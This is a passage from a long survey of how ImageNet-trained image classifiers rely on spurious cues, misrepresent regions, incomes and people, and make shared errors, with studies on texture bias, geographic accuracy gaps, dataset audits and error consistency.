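Models can also use an object's whole setting as a cue, not only particular things such as feeders and flags. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, separated the objects from their backgrounds, and recombined them. Networks did better than chance from the background alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues used the same pictures to test the effect of wrong backgrounds. They gave a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet a new final layer for the nine classes. It classified 92% of the objects correctly against plain black, but 86% when each object stood in front of a randomly chosen background. Since the network did so well with no background, its features must have held plenty of information about the objects themselves, and the random backgrounds lowered its accuracy by interfering.

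Six points is small compared with the errors on Spurious ImageNet, where the images contain a cue but not the object. Here the object is always visible, so the network can use the other cues it has learned.

### Is texture a misleading cue?

Texture is part of an object, as skin is part of an elephant, so it is not a spurious feature in the sense that a feeder is. It becomes misleading when an object has an unusual surface or when a drawing shows no surface detail. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues argued that ImageNet makes convolutional networks depend on texture far too much. They used a program to repaint pictures so that each had the outline of one object and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin, and counted how often the answer matched the shape.

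By this measure, Kirichenko and colleagues put ResNet-50's "shape bias" at 21.4%, while *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives 88% for children aged four to six. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted ImageNet so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81.4% when it trained on the repainted pictures, so a convolutional network can evidently learn to rely on shape when texture doesn't help. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 60.3%, which shows how useful texture is on ImageNet. Such a large loss may be avoidable. The 2025 paper reports a shape bias close to the human level, with a modest loss of accuracy, from training that imitates how human vision develops.

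*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original test. The repainting left colours and bits of outline in what was supposed to be pure texture. It also spread the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupied only one part. The human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues add that the test shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict, which need not be the cue it depends on in normal pictures.

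They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 everyday categories and smoothed away the texture with a filter, removed the colour, or cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large squares destroys the overall shape but leaves sizeable parts of the object intact, while shuffling 36 small ones breaks up those parts too. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

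A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without overall shape. When the images were split into 36 pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% on the split images, so the network's design alone does not determine this dependence.

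Burgert and colleagues' tests removed less of the texture than of the shape, though. By their measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while cutting it into 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape. The network may have coped well with smoothing partly because so much texture remained. Cutting a picture into squares 37 pixels wide breaks up large patterns as well as outlines, and it is hard to say where a local shape ends and a texture begins.

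Newer evidence supports a weaker form of the texture claim. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, used new conflict pictures made from 3D models. When the pictures gave only an object's outer contour, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Texture accounted for 44% of the answers that followed either cue, compared with almost 79% for ResNet-50 on the older pictures. The paper still finds networks more texture-biased than people. But its human volunteers were told to name either the shape or the texture, so their scores (87% for shape and 56% for texture) do not measure a preference. The clearer difference between networks and people is that the networks recognised neither cue in nearly four trials out of ten.

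There is more agreement that networks are poor at overall shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* had already reported that they pick up short edges and how these relate, but not how all the pieces fit together. The largest test so far was published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, some were patches of texture such as fur, and some filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept the detail but destroyed the outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and all of them did worse than the volunteers on silhouettes.

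These networks differed widely in design and training, so a weakness they all share is hard to attribute to ImageNet alone. But the balance between colour, texture and local shape seems to depend on the data. Burgert and colleagues also ran their test on networks trained for other fields. Those for medical images depended most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did.

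### Repairing a network without new pictures

A network that has learned about both birds and feeders may only need a change in how much each counts. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In its training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet, on these pictures. Its accuracy was only 73.8% on the worst-handled combination of bird and background, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the worse-handled type of bird was 93.7%. The network had learned to tell the birds apart almost as well as one that had never seen a background, and the weights of its final layer caused the problem.

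So they replaced that layer with a new one trained on a small set of pictures in which each type of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. This takes much less computation than training the whole network. Averaged over several runs, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The fall is expected because the background usually matches the bird in that mix.

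Retraining only the final layer gave uneven results on ImageNet. It made ResNet-50 better at classifying objects on random backgrounds, with little loss of accuracy on normal pictures, but it was less effective at reducing reliance on texture. Retraining the layer on repainted pictures raised the shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11 points. Training the whole network on those pictures gave a shape bias of 81.4%. When the layer was retrained on a mixture of repainted and normal pictures, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but the shape bias reached just 30.6%. Retraining the final layer can only use what the earlier layers have learned. In a test with artificial pictures, the task was to recognize a car or a truck, but a simple digit in each picture always predicted the label. A new final layer could not restore the lost accuracy because the network had not learned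 enough about the vehicles.

The method also needs pictures that show the class without the cue, which Wang and colleagues found in ImageNet itself. For each of their 357 classes, they took the 100 training pictures with the lowest spuriosity, such as otters on land, and used them to adjust the final layers of five networks. The accuracy gap between high-ranked and low-ranked pictures fell by 10 to 20 points, to under 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Using the same number of randomly chosen pictures did not close the gap, so the improvement depended on which pictures were chosen. However, they measured the improvement with the same rankings they had used to choose the pictures, so the networks may still rely on cues that the rankings missed.

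Neuhaus and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

repaired score = score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0), summed over the class's spurious components

For a different network, SpuFix first finds the direction among that network's features that best tracks the same component across the training pictures. It raised the adversarially trained network's score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763. Ordinary networks gained much less (ConvNeXt-L went from 0.803 to 0.819), but their ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The adversarially trained network lost 0.6 points of accuracy, partly on pictures that the original network had classified correctly from the surroundings alone. In many test pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam", the crop that the network receives does not include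 the object.

All of these repairs require someone to find the cue first, and removing one cue can make networks rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to other pictures, a wide range of networks became more likely to answer "carton". They also tested existing methods for reducing reliance on a known cue, and found that reducing reliance on one, such as background or texture, often increased reliance on others.

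## Which people and places does ImageNet misrepresent?

The Chinese watermark on ImageNet's photographs of cartons probably reflects where those photographs came from. A photograph's origin also affects what a stove, a house or a bridegroom looks like in it. If most pictures of a class come from a few countries, a network may learn how the object looks there and fail to recognize it elsewhere.

### Where the pictures come from

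ImageNet does not list where its photographs were taken, so Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, inferred the country from web addresses and surrounding text. About 45% of the pictures they could locate in the full collection came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, although China and India together had over a third of the world's people. They could locate only a minority of the pictures, and the rest may be distributed differently. But DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, mapped ImageNet's Flickr pictures and also found too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

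DeVries and colleagues attribute part of the skew to language. Most image datasets start from a list of English words, so a garment or festival with no English name gets no class. Flickr searches for "wedding" or "spices" return visibly different pictures in Hindi and English, even though the words translate exactly. ImageNet's makers translated their queries into four languages, but not Hindi, and the categories still came from an English dictionary.

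To see whether this affects models, Shankar and colleagues asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from a community they identified with that matched certain labels. A network trained on ImageNet-1k was much less confident of "bridegroom" on these pictures than on the standard test pictures, and often labeled them "chain mail". Heatmaps showed that it had relied mostly on the men's faces, not their clothes, so the cause of the error is unclear. A network trained on OpenImages also did badly on the Hyderabad bridegrooms, so the problem is not unique to ImageNet.

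### Accuracy by income and region

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. It includes each family's monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. DeVries and colleagues ran 20,455 of the photographs through five commercial recognition services and one network trained on public data. They counted a system as correct if any of its top five guesses matched the object.

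Accuracy was about 10% lower for photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems misclassified the soap in one Nepalese home as food. Poverty and geography overlap, but accuracy also rose with income among photographs from India alone, so location can't fully explain the differences.

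These results are weak evidence about ImageNet itself, because none of the six systems was a standard ImageNet-1k model. Some of the gap comes from Dollar Street's labels, which sometimes name an object by its use. For example, a photo labeled "refrigerator" from a poorer home can show the pots and pans a family uses to keep food cool.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, tested ImageNet's pictures more directly. They paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object, and collected 61,940 pictures spread almost evenly over six regions. Each object had to be well lit and fill at least a quarter of the frame. They then trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50, which had learned its features from other pictures without labels, on 38,353 ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. In a second version, they replaced about three-quarters of those pictures with GeoDE's.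 The table also includes CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures.

| Region | Final layer trained on ImageNet | Final layer trained on GeoDE and ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Central and South America | 68.6% | 89.1% | 84.4% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 78.7% |

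East Asia scored almost as low as Africa. Most of its pictures came from China, Japan and South Korea, so poverty is unlikely to be the main reason there. Local designs seem to matter. CLIP recognised 95% of the stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia.

Replacing training pictures with GeoDE's cut the gap between Europe and Africa from 7.2 points to 3.3. The number of training pictures and the model's earlier layers stayed the same, so the choice of pictures matters. But errors fell everywhere, and Africa's error rate did not improve relative to Europe's, going from about a quarter higher to a third higher. Some of the overall gain came from training and testing on photographs taken in the same way. On 13 kinds of object from Dollar Street, accuracy rose less, from 60% to 69%.

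### Have newer models closed the gap?

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy had larger gaps in accuracy between regions on Dollar Street. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on European homes improved almost twice as fast as accuracy on African ones. The gap averaged 14.5 points for the ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Part of this trend is arithmetic, because a model with low accuracy everywhere can't have a large gap. On GeoDE, ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of the gap.

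Models from 2025 still have large gaps in accuracy across household incomes and regions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the following accuracies for DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2 and an older model, SEERv2.

| Model | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

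The income gap shrank from 26.9 points to 21.3 across these models, so better models do not always have larger gaps. The *SigLIP 2* (2025) family, which learns from web pictures with captions in many languages, made less progress. Its largest model scores 95.7% on GeoDE but only 57.2% on Dollar Street, where its accuracy differs by 28.3 points between income levels. Models of the same size from the previous generation had nearly the same gaps. The DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 figures come from different scoring methods, so they don't show which model is better. *STAMP* (September 2026), which presents a way to predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, still found that better models gained more on higher-income homes in a small Dollar Street subset.

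GeoDE may now be too easy to reveal much. Its contributors were told to photograph a single object in clear view, while Dollar Street shows objects as families keep them and sometimes labels them by their use. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed", so a model that correctly answers "mat" is marked wrong.

Replacing ImageNet with a larger web collection does not remove the geographic skew. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) studied three collections widely used to train newer models. Among pictures whose English captions name a place, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. With Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, which supports the view that the language of a search strongly affects which places appear.

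### The categories for people

ImageNet-21k took 2,832 categories of people from WordNet. ImageNet-1k has only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Criticism of ImageNet's labels for people therefore applies mainly to ImageNet-21k and to models pre-trained on it.

The best-known criticism is *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. They found a child in sunglasses under a label for failures and losers, and a young man drinking beer under one for alcoholics. They argue that nothing in a photograph could justify such labels, and that a system trained on them repeats the old mistake of judging character from appearance. Their website ImageNet Roulette let visitors upload a portrait and see which of these labels a network gave it.

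ImageNet's maintainers began their own review in 2018, before the essay appeared. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had twelve graduate students flag every category that might offend. The students flagged slurs, but also labels such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", which are harmless in themselves but could hurt someone if a machine applied them to a photograph. Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only categories with an average rating of at least 4.

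| Judgement | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

ImageNet's original voting procedure failed to remove categories that can't be shown in a picture, partly because search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian" returns pictures of people in traditional costume, and workers asked whether such a picture shows a Bahamian will tend to say yes, so it enters the dataset as an example of what Bahamians look like.

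The 2019 paper announced a plan to remove the unsafe categories. The full collection that the maintainers released in 2021 has 19,167 categories, 2,674 fewer than before, matching the number in the first two rows of the table. Models trained on the older version are still in circulation, and the clean-up did not change ImageNet-1k.

Yang and colleagues also examined who appears in 139 of the 158 remaining categories, using 100 pictures from each. Women appeared less often than men. On average, 6.2% of the skin-colour labels in a category were "dark", compared with 66.4% for "rapper". To avoid publishing guesses about individuals, the team proposed a website that would rebalance a category by leaving out some pictures of the over-represented group.

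These counts describe the dataset, not the behaviour of models. In a small experiment, the team trained a network on 143 of the inoffensive categories. It correctly classified 63.8% of images in the categories that people found easy to picture and 53.0% in the others. One exception among the harder-to-picture categories was "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), where it reached 89%. Many of those images showed ancient artefacts, so the network could score well without recognising a person.

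### People in the background of other classes

ImageNet-1k has few classes for people, but many of its pictures include people, for example holding a fish or walking a dog. In *Large image datasets: A pyrrhic win for computer vision?* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that some of ImageNet's pictures were pornographic or voyeuristic and that the people in them had not agreed to be included. Some of these pictures were in clothing classes such as "bikini", so cleaning up the person categories does not remove them.

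The maintainers next blurred faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found faces in 243,198 pictures, about 17% of ImageNet-1k. Networks trained and tested on versions with hidden faces lost at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, though they lost more on objects that people hold to their faces, such as harmonicas. The features they learned were about as useful for other tasks as those learned from the original pictures. Hiding faces does not change which people the pictures show or how they are dressed and posed.

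Networks can learn stereotypes from those pictures even without labels. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan adapted a psychological test of associations to two networks trained on ImageNet-1k pictures alone. For a picture w, they calculated

s(w) = average similarity of w to set A − average similarity of w to set B

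where similarity compares the lists of features that the network produces for two pictures. Set A might show careers and set B family life. They then compared two groups of people, such as men (X) and women (Y):

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both groups

A positive d means that the network's features place men closer than women to careers. The two networks reproduced eight biases that psychologists had documented in people, some harmless (a preference for flowers over insects) and some concerning race and gender. When one network completed portraits cropped below the neck, it put 52.5% of the women in a bikini or low-cut top and 42.5% of the men in a suit or other work clothes.

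WordNet's labels can't have caused this, because neither network was trained on them. The most likely source is how web pictures portray men and women. However, the tests used small sets of pictures and measured associations rather than wrong decisions. An association in a network's features may or may not remain after fine-tuning for a particular job.

### Wild animals

ImageNet's geographic skew extends to its wildlife classes, where the choice of species and pictures favours the United States and Europe. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and David Rolnick reported this in *Bugs in the Data* (2022), for which they had ecologists check all 13,450 validation pictures in the 269 wild-animal classes of ImageNet-1k. The ecologists judged 12% of the labels wrong, and in some classes more than 90%. Several classes also overlapped or had no clear definition.

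These pictures are in the validation set, so a model that learned the same mistakes from the training pictures scores higher for repeating them. The audit did not measure how often this happens.

### A test set made with consent

To test how a model treats different people, a developer needs pictures with reliable information about those people, which ImageNet lacks. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in 2025, has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent, received payment and can withdraw their pictures. They also described their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so testers don't have to guess these from appearance the way Yang and colleagues' workers did.

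FHIBE is designed to test models on tasks such as finding faces and locating body parts. Sony AI found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns and traced part of the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group, which a count of errors by gender alone would have missed. With about 10,000 pictures, FHIBE is far too small to replace ImageNet for training. It also doesn't test whether models recognise objects in different places, such as a stove in Lagos.

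## Do models trained on the same data fail on the same images?

Many models have low average accuracy on the same ImageNet classes, but two of these models may still misclassify different images within those classes. To find out whether models fail on the same images, researchers have to compare their answers image by image.

### Measuring shared failure

Two good classifiers agree on most pictures even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's ratings. They recorded only whether each classifier was right or wrong on each picture, and called the result error consistency:

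κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. For classifiers with accuracies p and q that err independently, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 if the classifiers err on exactly the same pictures, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

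Suppose models A and B are each right on 80% of pictures. By chance, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. They disagree on the other 10%, and since they are equally accurate, each errs alone on 5%. Each errs on 20%, so both err on 15% of pictures, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Someone who used B to check A would therefore find B wrong on three-quarters of A's mistakes, compared with one-fifth if their errors were independent.

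In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the kappa of two equally accurate classifiers as the share of pictures on which one copies the other's result, assuming it answers independently on the rest. Here, B behaves as if it copied A's result on 69% of the pictures.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines another measure, outcome homogenization, as the rate at which all systems fail the same person, or here the same picture, divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. For A and B it is 15 / 4 = 3.75. For two models with the same error rate e, this ratio equals 1 + κ(1 − e)/e, so it depends heavily on accuracy. If A and B improved to 95% accuracy with the same kappa, they would both fail on only about 3.5% of pictures, but the ratio would rise to 14.

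Klein and colleagues stress that a gap in accuracy between two models limits how high their kappa can go. If one model is right on 80% of pictures and the other on 60%, the first must be right where the second is wrong on at least 20%, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.55 however similar the models are. Kappa estimates are also noisy. The 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 test pictures, and some of the best-known comparisons used only 160.

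### How much the errors overlap

The 66 ImageNet models described earlier, which agreed on 85% of test images when 62% would be expected by chance, have an average kappa of roughly 0.6. Geirhos and colleagues found similar values when they tested sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, on pictures that look nothing like ImageNet's: line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect.

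The networks agreed with one another more than people did. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. It averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50.

Networks seem to make similar errors even when they learn their features without labels. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 networks trained with labels to eight that had learned their features from images alone. Errors overlapped as much between the two groups as within them. But the eight still needed a final layer trained on labels, and all of them used the ResNet-50 design.

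The largest of these comparisons is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which covers 52 models, 17 sets of altered pictures and 85,120 answers from 90 volunteers. On sketches, most of the models made much the same errors, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers and whether or not they were trained with labels. The main exceptions were trained on far more pictures and made errors closer to people's. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, and two ordinary convolutional networks called SWSL were trained on 940 million.

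This suggests that training data matters, but on twelve of the 17 test sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On *LAION-C* (2025), a test designed for models trained on huge web collections, kappa between models and people is still only 0.15 to 0.45. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 results with confidence intervals and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many of the reported differences between models are too small to distinguish from noise.

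In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) used a simpler measure on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They divided the number of pictures that both models in a pair fail by the number that at least one fails. For models A and B above, this would be 15 / 25 = 60%, compared with 11% for independent errors. Across 40 models, the overlap was above 40%, and within a family such as the EfficientNets or the CLIP models, it was typically over 80%. Models from different families can share ImageNet too, so the higher overlap within families suggests that design and training method also matter. The figure for all 40 may be somewhat inflated, because Chegini and Feizi trained every model's final layer on the same small set of ImageNet pictures.

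ImageNet-A, a test set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is more direct evidence that models fail on the same images. They collected photographs and kept those that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified. Other ImageNet networks of the time also misclassified most of these photographs, though they weren't used to choose them. If errors were independent, the other networks would have done about as well on these photographs as on any others. But this selection method also favours photographs that are hard for any classifier, and some that are mislabelled, so ImageNet-A is better evidence that failures are shared than that shared data causes them.

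### Data against design

The 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues includes a more direct test of the cause. They compared the errors of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with those of four other networks. Three were also trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, an older convolutional network; ViT-S, a small transformer; and BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches of a picture. The fourth was another ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version in which texture no longer predicts the label. The table gives kappa for each pair.

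| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylized pictures | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

On four of the five test sets, changing the training data lowered kappa more than switching to a transformer did, and much more than switching to VGG-16 did. Switching to a transformer also lowered it considerably. On edge drawings, the transformer's kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.41, compared with 0.68 for VGG-16.

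Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks with different designs learn similar rules, and so make similar errors, because they learn the same shortcuts. If a dataset contains cues that easily predict the label, any network flexible enough to use them will find them. They add that this would also fit the finding that attacks made for one model often work on others. BagNet-9, which can see only tiny patches, was a test of this idea. It cannot use every shortcut, so its errors should differ from ResNet-50's, and on most of the test sets they did.

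The explanation has weaknesses, several of which Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. On silhouettes, changing the data made almost no difference (0.67 versus 0.71). On images with conflicting shape and texture, BagNet-9 was nearly as consistent with ResNet-50 as the transformer was. Geirhos and colleagues offer possible reasons but accept that the hypothesis may be wrong.

The choice of Stylized-ImageNet is probably a bigger problem. It consists of ImageNet's own photographs, repainted, with the same classes and labels, so it still has many of the same feeders and anglers. The test shows that removing one very useful cue changes which pictures a network gets wrong. It doesn't show the effect of training the same network on ordinary photographs from another source. Differences in accuracy may also distort the comparison. A network trained on repainted pictures is presumably much better at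 recognising them, and a large gap in accuracy would lower kappa on the stylized test set even if the networks otherwise worked alike.

### Are some pictures simply hard?

The formula for chance agreement assumes that all pictures are equally hard. If they aren't, kappa can be high even between models that share nothing. Suppose 10% of pictures are so blurred or cluttered that every classifier fails on them, and two models with 80% accuracy err independently on the rest. They would both fail on about 11% of pictures, and their kappa would be 0.44.

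Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, argue that models trained on ImageNet mostly do fail on the same images. They trained variants of ResNet-18, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the random starting weights, the order of the training images or the optimizer. Kappa, which measures how far two networks agree beyond chance on which images they get right and wrong, stayed around 0.7 with the original network whatever they changed. Switching to a different architecture had about as little effect as allowing random variation in the hardware's arithmetic.

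Meding and colleagues also compared eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including a transformer, a network trained to resist attacks, and CLIP, which was trained on different data. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the validation images ("trivial" images) and wrong on 11.5% ("impossible" images). Known label errors explained only a small part of this agreement. When they removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa between many pairs of models fell close to zero.

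The procedure itself causes some of that fall. If you remove every picture on which two models agree, only disagreements remain, and kappa drops however similar the models are. The effect is weaker with eleven models, and Meding and colleagues point out that any two of them could still have agreed on the remaining pictures. But they used the same models to choose the pictures and to measure consistency. Measuring kappa in a separate group of models would have been a cleaner test.

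It is also unclear why networks fail on the impossible pictures. Volunteers shown one trivial and one impossible picture side by side could tell which was easier for a network 81% of the time. In a follow-up, eight people answered questions about 300 pictures. Networks were right on 61% of the pictures showing objects in a normal way and 34% of those showing them in a very odd way. They were right on 64% of the pictures with one clear main category and 37% of those without one.

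A picture with no main category is hard because ImageNet accepts only one answer, so training on different photographs would not help much. But a chair lying on its side is hard for a network partly because few chairs in its training pictures lie on their sides. When objects are presented in unusual ways like this, "image difficulty" and "shared training data" may refer to the same cause.

On line drawings and pictures with conflicting cues, people and networks failed on the same pictures about as often as expected by chance (kappa was close to zero). This is some evidence that the difficulty is not entirely in the pictures, because if it were, people and networks should fail on the same ones. But these pictures are artificial, and people may agree with networks more about blurred or cluttered photographs.

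Models can also fail on the same medical images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 magnified photographs of skin that every model in the study misclassified. Randomly shuffling the errors usually produced between zero and three such pictures. Shuffling treats all the pictures as equally hard, so the result rules out chance, but the shared errors could still come from ambiguous pictures. The paper lists the nature of the images, biases from training, and shared data and designs as possible causes.

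### What models have in common without sharing data

If shared data were the main reason models resemble each other, models trained on different data should have much less in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on the features of 162 models. They gave every model the same 22,248 photographs of objects and measured how similar each model's features were for each pair of photographs. They reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions (one might be high for animals and another for red things) and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models.

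Training data explained little of the result. Six models trained on ImageNet-1k had about the same average scores as six similar designs trained on ImageNet-21k. Seven CLIP models with the same design, each trained on a different web collection, also had similar scores. Design, size and ImageNet accuracy did not explain the scores either. The dimensions that most models shared tended to represent kinds of object, such as food or animals, and they predicted people's judgements of similarity better than the other dimensions did. Mahner and colleagues suggest that models converge on these shared dimensions because the dimensions reflect the visual world.

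This is good evidence that models do not need a common dataset to organise objects in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about whether they fail on the same images. Two models can both represent animals as a group and still make different mistakes about a particular otter. The most widely shared dimensions are mostly sensible, and a cue such as a feeder could easily be missing from a summary with only 50 dimensions. The score also does not directly test whether two models trained on the same data resemble each other more than two trained on different data, because it averages each model's resemblance to all the others.

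The content of the training images did matter in more extreme cases. Among four models that differed only in their training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k may be too similar to reveal an effect, since the first is a subset of the second.

The way a model classifies can also change its errors. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned programs that make pictures from text into classifiers. For two of the programs, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the method works as follows:

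1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. Ask the program to remove the noise, once for each class, with a prompt such as "a bad photo of a dog".
3. Choose the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original picture.

On images with conflicting shape and texture, ordinary classifiers made errors similar to one another's, while these generative classifiers made errors more like people's. Across all 17 test sets, agreement with people's errors (kappa) was 0.31 for Imagen and 0.21 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A very large transformer trained on four billion images reached only 0.26, so Imagen's higher score does not seem to come from more data alone.

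However, preferences for shape or texture largely explain the grouping on the pictures where the two conflict. The correct answer for those pictures is the shape, and Imagen chose the shape in 99% of the cases where it chose either cue, much as people do. Most ordinary classifiers prefer texture, so they were bound to fail on different pictures from Imagen. The generative classifiers also learned from different data, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

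### When every system fails the same person

Shared errors matter most when people depend on several systems at once. Someone rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every employer's software makes the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues extended the term to systems that only share components, such as training data, and tested whether sharing leads more systems to fail the same people.

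The experiments on shared data used tables of information about people rather than images, including 1,000 German credit contracts and US census records for 3.6 million people. The researchers trained separate models for related tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. In one condition, all the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from different people in the same dataset. Using the same records generally raised outcome homogenization but barely changed the models' individual error rates.

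In some runs, however, the models with separate records were the more homogeneous. The gap also closed as the training sets grew, because two large samples from one source are nearly interchangeable. If ImageNet behaves the same way, giving two developers different halves of it would do little to make their models fail on different images. Meding and colleagues' results also suggest this, since kappa stayed around 0.7 when they used disjoint samples of the data. For large datasets, using pictures from the same source may matter more than using the same pictures.

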